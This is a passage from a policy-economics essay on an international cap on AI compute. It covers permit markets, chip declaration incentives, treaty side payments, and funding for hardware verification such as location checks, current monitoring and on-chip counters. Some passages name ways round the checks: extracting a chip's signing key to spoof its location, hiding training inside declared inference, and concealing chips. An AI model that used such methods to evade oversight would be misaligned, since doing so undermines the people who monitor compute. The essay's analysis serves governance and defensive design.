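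- An analyst at RHB Investment Bank, also in The Business Times, expects chip orders for data centres under construction or close to contract to remain largely intact for six to twelve months.

Most of the expected losses are in projects for Chinese customers, which are the ones the rule is meant to discourage. ChinaTalk estimates that such rentals provide about a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models. The rule would have a spillover if it also reduced projects unrelated to Chinese customers. The bank's pause on new deals might be an early sign of this, but Kenanga's forecast suggests otherwise. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, the Malaysian state with the most data centres, said that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective".

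But within days, there was some support for investors' fear that one measure will lead to another. The rule exempts shipments to qualifying American companies from its new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. On the Friday after its release, Gulf News reports, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, the customers Kenanga's analysts were relying on. This was only a threat, and it came from a government that wants to win an AI race, so it may not show how a government enforcing a cap would behave, but it does make the power-plant investor's worry harder to dismiss.

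### If the ceiling will rise

The spillover argument is stronger if the cap is temporary. In Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China raise the ceiling on AI capabilities together, at the same rate. If companies dismantle their chip factories before the ceiling rises, they may be unable to supply the compute it then allows. In 2026 company leaders already named chip manufacturing as the main bottleneck in adding compute, according to the Center for a New American Security, a research institute (CNAS 2026).

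Ordinary replacement would preserve much of this capacity. In the example, factories make 1.25 million chips a year to keep the stock at five million. If governments then let the stock grow to eight million over two years, factories would have to make about 2.75 million a year. Spreading the growth over six years would lower that to about 1.75 million a year at first, so a gradual schedule reduces the need for idle factories. Making phone chips can also keep factories' engineers in practice.

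Suppose some extra capacity is still needed. An idle production line costs $2 billion a year to maintain for five years, and its owner will make $15 billion if the cap then rises. If we ignore interest, he keeps the line if he thinks the chance of a rise is above 67%. If he puts it at 60%, he expects to make $9 billion after spending $10 billion, so he closes the line.

A government could promise the investor higher returns later. It would have to raise the $15 billion to about $16.7 billion, and he would have to believe a promise about what a different government will do in five years. He would also earn nothing until the ceiling rose, which would give him a strong reason to press for it to rise early, whether or not that was safe.

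A standby payment avoids most of this. The government pays the owner each year to keep the line ready, much as some electricity systems pay power plants to be available. In the example, $200 million a year would cover the $1 billion he expects to lose. If he doubted that the ceiling would ever rise, he would need the full $2 billion, and the government could ask for a share of any later profits in return. He only has to trust the government for a year at a time, and inspectors can check that the line is there. The payment shouldn't be much more than he needs, or he will want the cap to last forever.

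Public ownership would remove the need to persuade a private investor. The government would buy the production line, pay for its upkeep and take the later profits. But it would still need engineers who know how to run the line, and probably the company that employs them. Many of the most advanced factories are in Taiwan, where neither the American nor the Chinese government could simply buy them. Each side might also worry more about idle factories owned by the other side's government than about ones owned by a company with customers in both countries.

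Any spare capacity makes breakout easier, whoever owns it. An idle factory is less dangerous than a warehouse of finished chips because it needs time to produce them, but a government should still keep no more spare capacity than its schedule for raising the ceiling requires. A standby payment for a small amount of capacity therefore seems better than a general promise of high returns, which could attract far more.

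### Narrower assurances

A published rule would address part of the worry. It could state how the government calculates replacement cost, how much notice it gives before changing the tax, and that the tax ends with the cap. The American rule of November 2026 lacks this kind of detail. ChinaTalk reports that officials will review licence applications case by case, with no stated factors. Malaysia's trade minister still said the rule would give investors "clear direction", according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, though he also sought clarification on licensing. A later legislature could repeal the published rule, but it would have to do so openly, which would give investors notice.

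Governments could also guarantee replacement cost. If the rental price fell to $1.20 an hour, owners would be 80 cents short of the $2 they need. Covering the shortfall for all five million chips would cost about $35 billion a year, and much of that would go to owners who bought their chips before the guarantee existed. Covering only the 1.25 million chips replaced in one year would cost about $8.8 billion a year. Even this narrower guarantee would protect buyers against ordinary changes in demand, a risk other investors bear themselves.

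A cheaper guarantee would cover only losses that the government causes by lowering the ceiling faster than scheduled. An owner who had to switch off a $46,000 chip halfway through its life would receive about $23,000. For 500,000 chips that comes to $11.5 billion, or about a month of the scarcity rent in the example. The government should set this money aside from the rent in advance. If it had to find the money first, it might hesitate to lower the ceiling when new evidence of danger appeared.

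The law could also specify that the tax covers AI chips above a stated performance and excludes power plants, factories and ordinary servers. It could confirm that companies may still deduct depreciation and interest, which would answer Keen's example. Limits based on hardware are probably easier to trust than limits based on use. The American rule exempts compute that companies use exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which videos to show. ChinaTalk warns that the exemption's effect depends on how officials interpret it. They could read it broadly enough to exempt much of the compute in Johor, or so strictly that the rule covers owners who expected to be exempt.

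## Rewards for efficient use, honest declaration and joining the agreement

Besides timely replacement, a government that enforces a cap wants chip holders to use their chips for the work that people value most and to declare where the chips are. It also wants other governments to join the agreement. Rewards can help with these three aims, but what a holder paid for his chips is a poor guide to how large the rewards should be.

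### Who ends up using the permits

In the example with five million chips, replacement cost is $2 an hour and the scarcity rent is $3. A company with a free permit and work worth $3 an hour would have $1 left after paying for the chip, so it does better to rent the permit out for $3. A drug company with work worth $7 an hour can pay for both the chip and the permit and still come out $2 ahead. If the government had given the permit to the drug company, the drug company would have kept it and the chip would do the same work. The initial allocation only changes which company gets the $3.

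The economist David Montgomery established a general version of this in 1972. According to Resources' *Economics and Politics in California*, he showed that the initial distribution of pollution allowances affects neither total emissions nor which firms cut theirs. *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (Hahn and Stavins, 2011) calls this the independence property and notes that it holds only under certain conditions. Where it holds, a government can hand out allowances to win political support without raising the cap's total cost.

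The same result weakens the case for giving permits to current chip owners. If letting holders sell permits is enough for the permits to reach the same users, whoever receives them first, then giving them to chip owners doesn't improve how anyone uses the chips.

The result fails if one holder is large enough to move the price. Suppose one company has permits for four million of the five million chips. It could let half a million chips wear out and leave those permits unused, which would raise the price from $5 to $5.50. It would then earn $12.25 million an hour above replacement cost, compared with $12 million if it used every permit. In this example, leaving permits unused raises profit only for a company with more than 60% of them.

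Collecting the $3 only on chips that are running would make this much worse, because a large holder could avoid the charge by running fewer. The company with four million permits would do best to run two million chips, which would push the price up to $7. The charge should therefore apply to every permit, used or not. It should also be a fixed amount. If the government instead took everything an owner earned above $2, he would gain nothing by finding a customer who pays more.

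A company may also hoard permits to keep a competitor out. Suppose a permit earns its holder $3 an hour, and a new AI company offers $5 an hour for it. If the new company would use the permit to take customers who bring the holder another $4 an hour, the holder would give up $7 to receive $5, so it refuses. Governments could limit how many permits one company may hold, or sell permits for short periods so that newcomers get regular chances to bid. A rule that cancels unused permits is riskier, because companies might run their chips on worthless jobs to keep their permits.

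A tonne of carbon dioxide also does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas the danger of compute depends on how it is used, and no market design removes this difference. Using 10^24 FLOP to answer customers' questions is much less worrying than using the same amount to train a new general model. Trade moves permits to whoever will pay most, which could well be the developer with the most dangerous plans. Permits for running existing models should therefore not be exchangeable for permits to train new ones.

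### When efficiency loosens the cap

Efficient use can also mean getting the same result from less compute. John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when one input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it, which economists call induced innovation. In the example, the cap raises the price of a chip-hour from $2 to $5. An algorithm that halves the compute a job needs now saves $2.50 instead of $1 for every chip-hour the job used to take. The saving depends on the price of compute, so it is the same whether chip owners or the public keep the scarcity rent.

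The best evidence comes from energy. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that higher energy prices had a strongly significant positive effect on energy-saving inventions. The quality of existing knowledge also mattered, so high prices lead to more invention when there are promising ideas to work on. *Fueling the innovative process* applies the same idea to oil prices and patents for fuel-efficient cars.

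Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, argue that American limits on chip exports gave Chinese developers a strong reason to economise on compute. DeepSeek built models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text and store a compressed record of earlier text. These models performed about as well as the leading ones at a fraction of the cost. But companies also have reasons to economise when chips are not scarce. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google, which can buy as many chips as it can afford, cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. So the export limits probably explain only part of DeepSeek's progress.

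In a carbon market, this kind of innovation helps everyone meet the limit at lower cost, as when a factory learns to make steel with less coal. Under a compute cap, however, better algorithms weaken the limit itself, because they let developers do more with the same amount of compute.

How quickly this happens is uncertain. The threefold yearly gain that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft relies on is an average of past progress. *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*, an unsigned online summary of research, gives a range of 16 to 60 times a year for developers catching up with a capability others have already reached, including improvements made after the main training run. Bornstein and Bedi put the largest training runs at close to 10^27 FLOP.

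| Yearly gain | What a run of 10^24 FLOP matches after three years | Time until it matches a run of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.3 years |
| 16 times | 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP | 1.7 years |

The lower rows almost certainly exaggerate what would happen over three years. Developers catch up partly by training small models on the output of large ones. If nobody may train a larger model, they will run out of better models to copy. A cap might also slow other algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute for experiments. The same summary attributes 91% of the efficiency gains at the 2025 frontier to two advances whose value depends on scale. One is the transformer, the design behind most language models, and the other is a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. Even so, at these rates catching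 up with today's largest models would take less than three years, so the higher estimates are a serious problem for a fixed ceiling.

Even at the slow rate, inspectors would have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster threefold each year to hold capability steady. The draft's limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

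### Restricting, publishing or encouraging better algorithms

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on more efficient general AI. They fear sudden advances more than steady ones. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Another such advance could arrive with little warning. A completely different approach to AI might need so much less compute that a cap on chips would hardly matter.

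Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also make sure that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. The ban would also work against an incentive created by the cap, because the scarcer compute becomes, the more a banned algorithm is worth to someone who uses it secretly.

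Plan A has the American and Chinese governments limit the pace of algorithmic progress but make companies publish nearly all of their AI research. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, explains that companies race for better algorithms to gain an advantage over competitors, so they would have much less reason to race if competitors could see every discovery immediately. Secret projects could read the research too. The supplement's very rough estimate is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this policy, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed data centres that they could not leave. The supplement accepts the leaks because it treats bad regulation as the greater worry, and outside experts could help to correct bad regulation if they saw the research.

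Publication probably weakens the incentive less than the supplement suggests. A company that halves its compute bill saves money even if competitors later do the same. Researchers have also often given away important discoveries, including the transformer, which Google published in 2017.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the further worry that methods which companies publish and regulators then ban would accumulate, and that a government that abandoned the deal could use them all almost at once. That government would also have far more compute to run them on, because Plan A lets the world's stock grow about ten-thousandfold by 2040. The essay leans towards the opposite plan, in which governments stop adding hardware and let software improve slowly. Under that plan, the reward that scarcity creates for better algorithms would be a problem only if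 it made software improve too fast.

Bornstein and Bedi simply want more efficiency. They worry about electricity use, and about academics and small companies that can't afford to compete. They would leave training alone and cap only inference, with free allowances that each company receives according to

*allowances = O × B × C*

where *O* is the company's output (for AI, the compute it uses), *B* is a benchmark for the energy each operation should take, and *C* is an adjustment that regulators can use to favour or penalise a company. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute, the benchmark is one unit of energy for each, and *C* is 1. It receives allowances for 100 units of energy. If its chips need only 0.8 units, it can sell the 20 it has left over, or it can run 125 units of compute.

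In their model a company uses

*x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))*

units of compute, where *a* is the cost of a unit, *b* is the price of an allowance for it, and *k* describes how quickly extra compute improves the results. If *k* is 1, *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.03, the company uses 5 units, compared with 10 if allowances cost nothing. The number of allowances it received doesn't appear in the formula, so this is the independence property again. But the model covers only one year. Under the allocation rule, a company that uses more compute could receive more allowances later, and this would weaken its reason to save.

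As a safety measure, the scheme would have other gaps. Its allowances are for energy, so companies could run more compute as chips became more energy-efficient. Companies could also save allowances, so one that used none for three years could use four years' worth in the fourth. That matters little for the climate but could matter a great deal if the cap is meant to prevent sudden bursts of computation. Most importantly, Bornstein and Bedi hope that efficiency will let small companies do what only giants can do now, which is what Scher and colleagues fear.

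Some kinds of efficiency avoid the conflict. If owners keep their chips busy 84% of the time instead of 70%, customers get a fifth more compute without any new algorithm, and a limit on operations per training run stays as strict as before. Owners already have good reason to do this when compute is scarce, so the government doesn't need to pay them for it.

### Getting owners to declare their chips

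Under a permit system, hiding a chip can be profitable. In the example, an owner who runs a chip without a permit avoids paying $3 an hour, or about $26,000 a year. If inspectors have a one-in-four chance of finding the chip each year, a penalty of about $105,000 would make hiding it unprofitable. If the government confiscates the chip, its value can count toward the penalty.

The government could instead pay owners to declare. A payment of $5,000 a year for each declared chip would reduce the necessary penalty to about $85,000. But paying this for all five million chips would cost $25 billion a year, and most of the money would go to owners who would have declared anyway. To do without penalties, the government would have to pay the full $26,000, which amounts to giving back the scarcity rent. Penalties would cost much less, because hardly anyone would have to pay them if they worked.

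A penalty deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A small company with a thousand hidden chips would owe $105 million, but if it has only $10 million, the other $95 million adds no deterrence. Owners who miss the deadline may also keep hiding their chips because they are afraid to come forward. A short amnesty at the start would encourage them to declare and have little downside, provided that owners don't expect another one.

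Payments can't replace inspections. Scher and colleagues argue that some owners will refuse to submit their chips, and that even willing governments will suspect each other of holding some back. They want to find chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use and surprise inspections. There is still a decent case for reimbursing owners for costs the agreement imposes, such as moving a cluster to a declared site. An owner could show the bill for the move, and the original price of the chips would be irrelevant.

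Paying owners to surrender chips for destruction is harder to get right. If a government offers $12,000 for an old chip that sells abroad for $8,000, dealers will import chips just to hand them in. If foreign factories can make more, the government is helping to pay for new production, much as carbon credits for HFC-23 paid factories to make more waste gas. If inspectors control production everywhere, the imports might be welcome, because each one reduces the number of chips outside the agreement.

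A deposit avoids most of this problem. Bornstein and Bedi describe deposit-refund schemes for bottles, in which customers pay a little extra and get it back when they return the empty bottle. A year after Michigan's scheme began, people were returning 95% of bottles. Bornstein and Bedi suggest that AI developers could pay a deposit before training a model and recover it later if the model has caused no safety problems.

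A buyer might pay a $10,000 deposit on each new chip and get it back with interest when an inspector watches the chip being destroyed. Nobody could profit by buying chips just to surrender them, since buyers would only recover their own money. The refund should cover broken chips too, because inspectors want to account for every chip. The deposit has to reflect what a hidden chip is worth to a cheat. If a smuggler will pay $50,000 above the legal price, losing a $10,000 deposit won't stop an owner from selling to him.

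Chips that companies bought before the scheme began carry no deposit. Demanding one when owners declare their chips would give them another reason to hide them. The government could instead offer a modest price for surrendering these chips, limited to those already in the country on a past date.

### What it costs to bring a country in

Although a government can fine a company that refuses to declare its chips, no authority can fine a country for refusing to sign a treaty. The economist Scott Barrett builds his theory of environmental treaties on this fact in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). A treaty lasts only if each member is better off inside than outside, and members sometimes have to ensure this by paying others what economists call side payments.

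One of Barrett's examples is the 1911 treaty on North Pacific fur seals. The largest herds bred on American and Russian islands, but Canadian and Japanese ships hunted the seals at sea, which was wasteful and was destroying the herds. The treaty banned hunting at sea. In return, the United States and Russia each promised 15% of the skins they took on land to Canada and another 15% to Japan. Canada and Japan received these shares because they could have gone on hunting, and the shares did not depend on what their ships had cost.

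The same reasoning applies to compute. Suppose joining a cap would cost a country $30 billion a year in lost AI income. Its membership would make the world safer, which is worth $20 billion a year to the country itself and $100 billion a year to the other members. The country will stay out unless the other members pay it at least $10 billion a year, and they would gain from paying anything up to $100 billion. The amount within that range depends on how well each side bargains.

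The country's past spending on chips does not directly affect any of these figures. If it spent $50 billion on hardware that is now obsolete, it can do little harm outside the agreement, so the others have little reason to pay it. The Netherlands could ask for a lot without owning many AI chips, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Members can offer rewards other than money. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions for countries that still refuse. Plan A goes further and changes who owns the compute. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports that the United States' share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. If past investment set the shares, China would stay at 8%. The essay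 objects that China would be in a much stronger position if the deal then broke down. Giving chips as a reward generally has this weakness. Access to models that run in another country provides many of the same benefits, and the other members can switch it off.

It is hard to say how much China would ask for. A critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario doubts that China would feel any need for a deal, since it is perhaps eight months behind the United States in AI models and ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. One of the scenario's authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the side that is falling behind generally does. If that is right, which country has to reward the other for joining may depend on which is ahead when the talks begin.

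One objection to side payments is that they reward threats. A country that knows it will be paid for joining has a reason to look reluctant, and perhaps to buy chips so that its refusal seems more dangerous. It would then be acting much like Cohen's kidnapper, who demands payment to solve a problem he created.

The reply is that a cap fails unless the main holders of compute join. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. If the danger is anything like as great as they think, refusing on principle to reward holders for joining would do far more harm than rewarding bad behaviour.

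Members can lower the payment, though, by restricting trade with countries that stay out. If the restrictions would cost the country in the example $8 billion a year, the payment it needs falls from $10 billion to $2 billion. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, combined trade restrictions of this kind with a fund for poorer members. Paying yearly also helps, because a country that leaves loses the remaining payments.

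Members could also agree that the treaty takes effect only if certain countries join. If one of those countries refused, it would lose the safety it would have gained from everyone else's restraint. If that safety is worth more than $10 billion a year to the country in the example, it should join without any payment. But it has to believe that the others would abandon the treaty without it, and countries that think superintelligence could kill everyone may struggle to convince it of that.

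A side payment for joining the agreement, however large, goes to a government. A government that receives $10 billion a year can spend the money on pensions. Its chip owners may ask for a share, but the other members have no reason to insist that they get one as long as the chips stay declared and within the cap.

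## Paying for verification and safety work

Members of an agreement can't insist that chips stay declared and within the cap unless they can check. Public money is therefore better spent on verification than on rewarding chip ownership, and the four premises of the incentive argument apply fairly well to verification.

Supporters of a cap want more verification, and so do some people who doubt that a cap is wise. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, but they still want the United States to speed up work on verification so that countries that distrust each other can make agreements if they need to.

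Private demand for verification tools is weak because hardly anyone yet has to prove to a foreign government what their chips are doing. AI companies have some commercial reasons to want tamper-proof hardware, such as protecting their models from theft. But Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a blog essay from early 2026, points out that chipmakers would probably have invested more in it already if those reasons were strong. Governments and suppliers may also be waiting for each other. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), the American government considers the tools too immature to support a treaty, and suppliers will have few customers until there is one.

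How the government pays determines whether a reward leads to new equipment and whether a smaller reward would be enough. If it pays only for devices that pass a test, it raises the return on equipment that doesn't exist yet, and competition between suppliers can keep the payment close to what they need.

### What governments would buy

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into checking that declared chips do what their owners claim and looking for undeclared chips. They describe six layers of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a country that defeats one could still get caught.

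A registry of chips is probably the simplest purchase, because few companies design or make advanced AI chips and they know their customers. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. In the example with five million chips, that would leave 75,000 unaccounted for. Plan A estimates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with a remainder that size.

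Inspectors can then count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could begin these inspections immediately. Inspectors could instead check each chip's location remotely by having it answer signals from servers in known places. If a reply arrives within ten milliseconds of the server sending its signal, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, since no signal travels faster than light. The main weakness is that anyone who extracts the secret key a chip uses to sign its replies can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

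It is harder to find out what a chip is computing. Researchers are working on several methods:

- **Classifying jobs by their outward signs.** Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their training as something else.
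- **Measuring electric current.** *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) draws on recordings from an Nvidia H200 chip, including some in which episodes of training are hidden in work declared as inference.
- **Recording network traffic.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that captures a cluster's traffic so that both sides can check it later. The design is still schematic.
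- **Repeating part of the work.** Inspectors run a sample of the declared jobs again on computers that both sides trust and compare the results.
- **Limiting connections.** Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. Scher and Thiergart think this would leave enough capacity to send text to customers, but too little for the chips to join a large training run efficiently.
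- **Counting operations on the chip.** One proposal would add 10,000 tiny security circuits that use up an allowance as the chip computes. They would take up less than 1% of an H100, but Ansari rates on-chip counting as still needing research.

Software that is 95% accurate can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones when the training it is looking for is rare. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs a day that it declares as inference, and 20 of them are really training. If the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it will catch 19 of the 20 but also flag about 500 real inference jobs. Inspectors would need a second method to find the training jobs among those flagged.

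Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and a government could start paying rewards for good information straight away. Baker and colleagues consider these programmes ready to use but can't say how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Baker and colleagues warn that more verification could expose trade secrets and concentrate power, particularly if the same device can also switch chips off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. A government that pays for these tools should therefore pay for the safeguards too.

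### How long it would take

The most widely used estimate of how long it would take to secure chips against tampering comes from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. They thought leading chip companies could do it with as little as 18 months of serious effort, or as much as four years. The time needed depends on whom the chips have to resist. In notes on its draft treaty, *If Anyone Builds It* uses the report's figure of two to five years for chips that must resist a capable government that would face major consequences if caught.

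| Source | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Secure chips from leading companies | 18 months to 4 years |
| If Anyone Builds It | Security against a government that fears getting caught | 2 to 5 years, then 1 to 2 to refit old chips |
| Scher and Thiergart | Designing and testing one device for existing chips | Under 2 years |
| Ansari | Counting operations on the chip | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more for wide use |
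| Forecasting AI Futures | Full tamper-proofing at major data centres | 6 to 12 years from early 2026 |
| Astral Codex Ten | Monitoring equipment for Plan A | 1 to 2 years |

Ansari, If Anyone Builds It and Forecasting AI Futures all rely on the CNAS report, so the table contains fewer independent opinions than rows. Experts also disagree about whether the hardest version, hardware that governments could use to check on each other, is possible at all. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates ranging from tens of millions of dollars and two years to "total impossibility".

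These estimates assume that somebody is doing the work. The treaty notes say there was no known significant progress more than a year after the CNAS report, so they count the two to five years from when they were written.

Installing the equipment takes time too. If owners replace 1.25 million of their five million chips each year, as in the earlier example, replacing them all with secure chips would take four years. Attaching devices to existing chips would be faster, and would avoid a rush to scrap chips early and produce more to replace them. This is a good reason to pay first for devices that fit existing chips, even if built-in security would eventually be better.

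### Who pays now

Very little money has gone into this work. Baker and colleagues found that the problems they list had received little to no work as of early 2025. The main exception was $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, which put a secure processor next to an AI chip to check that it follows agreed rules. A funder of work on large-scale risks later planned to give out another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware, according to Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*. Even at the upper end, the two sums together would buy only about 300 H100s, including their share of data centre costs.

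The work has been fragile as a result. A team demonstrated an early FlexHEG prototype in November 2024, but Forecasting AI Futures found no active FlexHEG projects by early 2026. A few start-ups continue. Lucid Computing, which has about 50 people, writes software that confirms which model a chip is running, and Amodo Design works on rerunning samples of declared jobs. Astral Codex Ten mentioned in July 2026 that its author had recently recommended grants to groups building the equipment Plan A needs.

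### Grants, prizes, mandates and promises to buy

Suppose a company could try to develop a monitor that attaches to a chip and records what it does. Development would cost $60 million and have a 50% chance of success. Each monitor would then cost $1,000 to make. If governments signed an agreement, they would buy five million monitors at $1,040 each, and the company would earn $200 million before development costs. But the company thinks there is only a 20% chance of an agreement, so its chance of earning the $200 million is 10%. Its expected earnings are therefore $20 million, less than the $60 million it would spend on development, so it doesn't start.

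To change its mind, a government has to add $40 million to what the company expects. It could do so in several ways:

| Method | What the government offers | Cost if development fails | Cost if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | $40 million in advance | $40 million | $40 million |
| Prize | $80 million for a monitor that passes a test | Nothing | $80 million |
| Promise to buy | $3,000 each for the first 40,000 monitors | Nothing | $120 million, including the monitors |

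A grant suits early research, when nobody can describe the finished product and a small team has no money of its own. But the government pays for effort and has to guess which team deserves support. A prize leaves that guess to the competitors, but they have to find the $60 million themselves. A company can also win with one excellent prototype that it never manufactures.

Some programmes combine prizes with grants. ARIA, a British government research agency, plans a multi-million-pound prize fund for tests of how securely AI agents deal with each other in hostile conditions. It also offers grants of £200,000 to £2 million for tools and basic research, according to *ARIA Scaling Trust*. The tool projects last three to twelve months. This arrangement would also suit verification of a compute cap, though the programme doesn't cover that, because the grants help small teams become able to compete.

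Prizes work particularly well for finding flaws because anyone can recognize a successful attack, such as opening a seal without leaving a mark, even though it may be hard to prove that the seal is secure. CNAS recommended a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of existing AI chips. Baker and colleagues propose holding such a contest after the first pilot projects and before mass production, while flaws are still cheap to fix.

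A government could also require the monitors. A $1,040 monitor adds about three cents an hour to the cost of a chip over four years. Under a binding cap on the number of chips, that would come out of the owner's scarcity rent, so customers would pay almost nothing extra. But a government can't usefully require a device that nobody has invented, and companies will tend to install the cheapest one that satisfies the wording, so mandates make more sense once a good device exists. According to Reuters' *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025), the technology and its cost were still open questions in both the administration's plan and bills before Congress.

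The purchase promise in the table is an advance market commitment, a contract in which a government agrees to pay a set price for a product that meets a standard, before anyone has developed it. In the example, the company would earn $80 million on the first 40,000 monitors if it succeeded, with or without an agreement. Unlike the winner of a prize, it would have to build a production line to collect the money.

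CNAS suggested a version that needs no public money. The US Commerce Department would promise chipmakers access to export markets if they built specified security features into their chips. This would be valuable to them because export limits have cost them a lot of revenue. It would be an awkward reward under a cap, since the government would be rewarding work on verification with permission to sell more chips. If the world's stock of chips is fixed, the sales would only change where the chips go. Otherwise, inspectors would get better tools but also have more hardware to inspect.

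### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-known advance market commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Poor countries needed the vaccine but couldn't pay much. Companies also had reason to fear that once they had built a factory, large buyers would push the price down to the cost of production. A supplier of chip monitors would face this same time-inconsistency problem.

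In 2009 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidize vaccine supply, a scheme described in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) by the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder. Companies signed ten-year contracts to supply vaccine for no more than $3.50 a dose. Each company's share of the subsidy depended on how much it promised to supply, relative to a target of 200 million doses a year. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, could earn $225 million, 15% of the subsidy. The money was paid as an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of the company's doses. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer each started with a contract of this size.

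Kremer, Levin and Snyder report that companies have developed three vaccines and that the programme has immunised more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. They also note that the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment, reached poor countries more slowly. But two vaccines can differ in many ways, so nobody knows how many of those lives ordinary purchasing would have saved.

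Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières object that most of the money went to two large companies that had developed their vaccines mainly for rich countries. This means the reward didn't cause the invention. Defenders can answer that the reward was mainly meant to get factories built, since the vaccines were already close to ready when donors chose the disease. The price may still have been generous, since the third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, later sold for about $2 a dose.

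Some verification products are in a similar position, since companies already know how to make power meters, cameras and simple location checks. A commitment to buy these should pay for quantity and speed, with little extra for research. Security against a determined government is much further off. The pneumococcal scheme provides hardly any evidence that a promise to buy would get such a product developed, and the promise might have to be far bigger to succeed.

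Monitors are also harder to test than vaccines. Clinical trials show fairly well whether a vaccine works, but a monitor might pass every test and fail a year later, when a government looking for a way around it finds a flaw. A buyer should therefore hold back part of the price and pay it in yearly instalments for as long as nobody has defeated the monitor. And since a monitor is useless in a treaty unless both sides trust it, the United States and China would ideally write the standard together.

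### A levy of 1%

In the example from *Returns on chips already built*, the cap creates $15 million an hour of scarcity rent. A 1% levy on this rent would raise about $1.3 billion a year, nearly the total that donors promised for the pneumococcal vaccine. The levy would take only three cents of the $3 of rent that owners earn per chip-hour, so it shouldn't affect the number of chips.

The sum is about 90 times the two grants for hardware, but it isn't excessive. Putting a $1,040 monitor on each of five million chips would cost $5.2 billion, or four years of revenue from the levy, and inspectors would cost extra.

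The levy raises nothing until there is a cap, but governments need the tools before then. If they spent $100 million a year from ordinary taxes for the four years before a cap, they could recover the $400 million from about four months of the levy. They would not recover the money if no cap arrived, although some of it would have bought better protection against chip smuggling and the theft of AI models.

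### Safety work is harder to measure

Safety work includes research on making AI systems behave as people intend, tests of whether they do, and safeguards against misuse. A cap gives people more time to do this work, so supporters of a cap have a reason to pay for it.

Companies already do some of it for commercial reasons, because customers want software that follows instructions. They have less reason to study dangers that would appear only in later systems or would mostly harm other people. Governments and charities pay for some of this research. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced 60 grants from an alignment research fund that had grown to £27 million, of which OpenAI had contributed £5.6 million. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.)

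Inspectors can count chips, but nobody has a comparable measure of safety. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current techniques for examining a model's inner workings inadequate to prove much about the model to outsiders. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, says that regulators may test frontier models but lack the means to test for the right risks or compare results between companies. It warns that without those means, mandates produce "the appearance of safety rather than the substance". Some funders are trying to improve measurement. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* summarises a 2026 call for research from the charity Schmidt Sciences that includes this among its aims.

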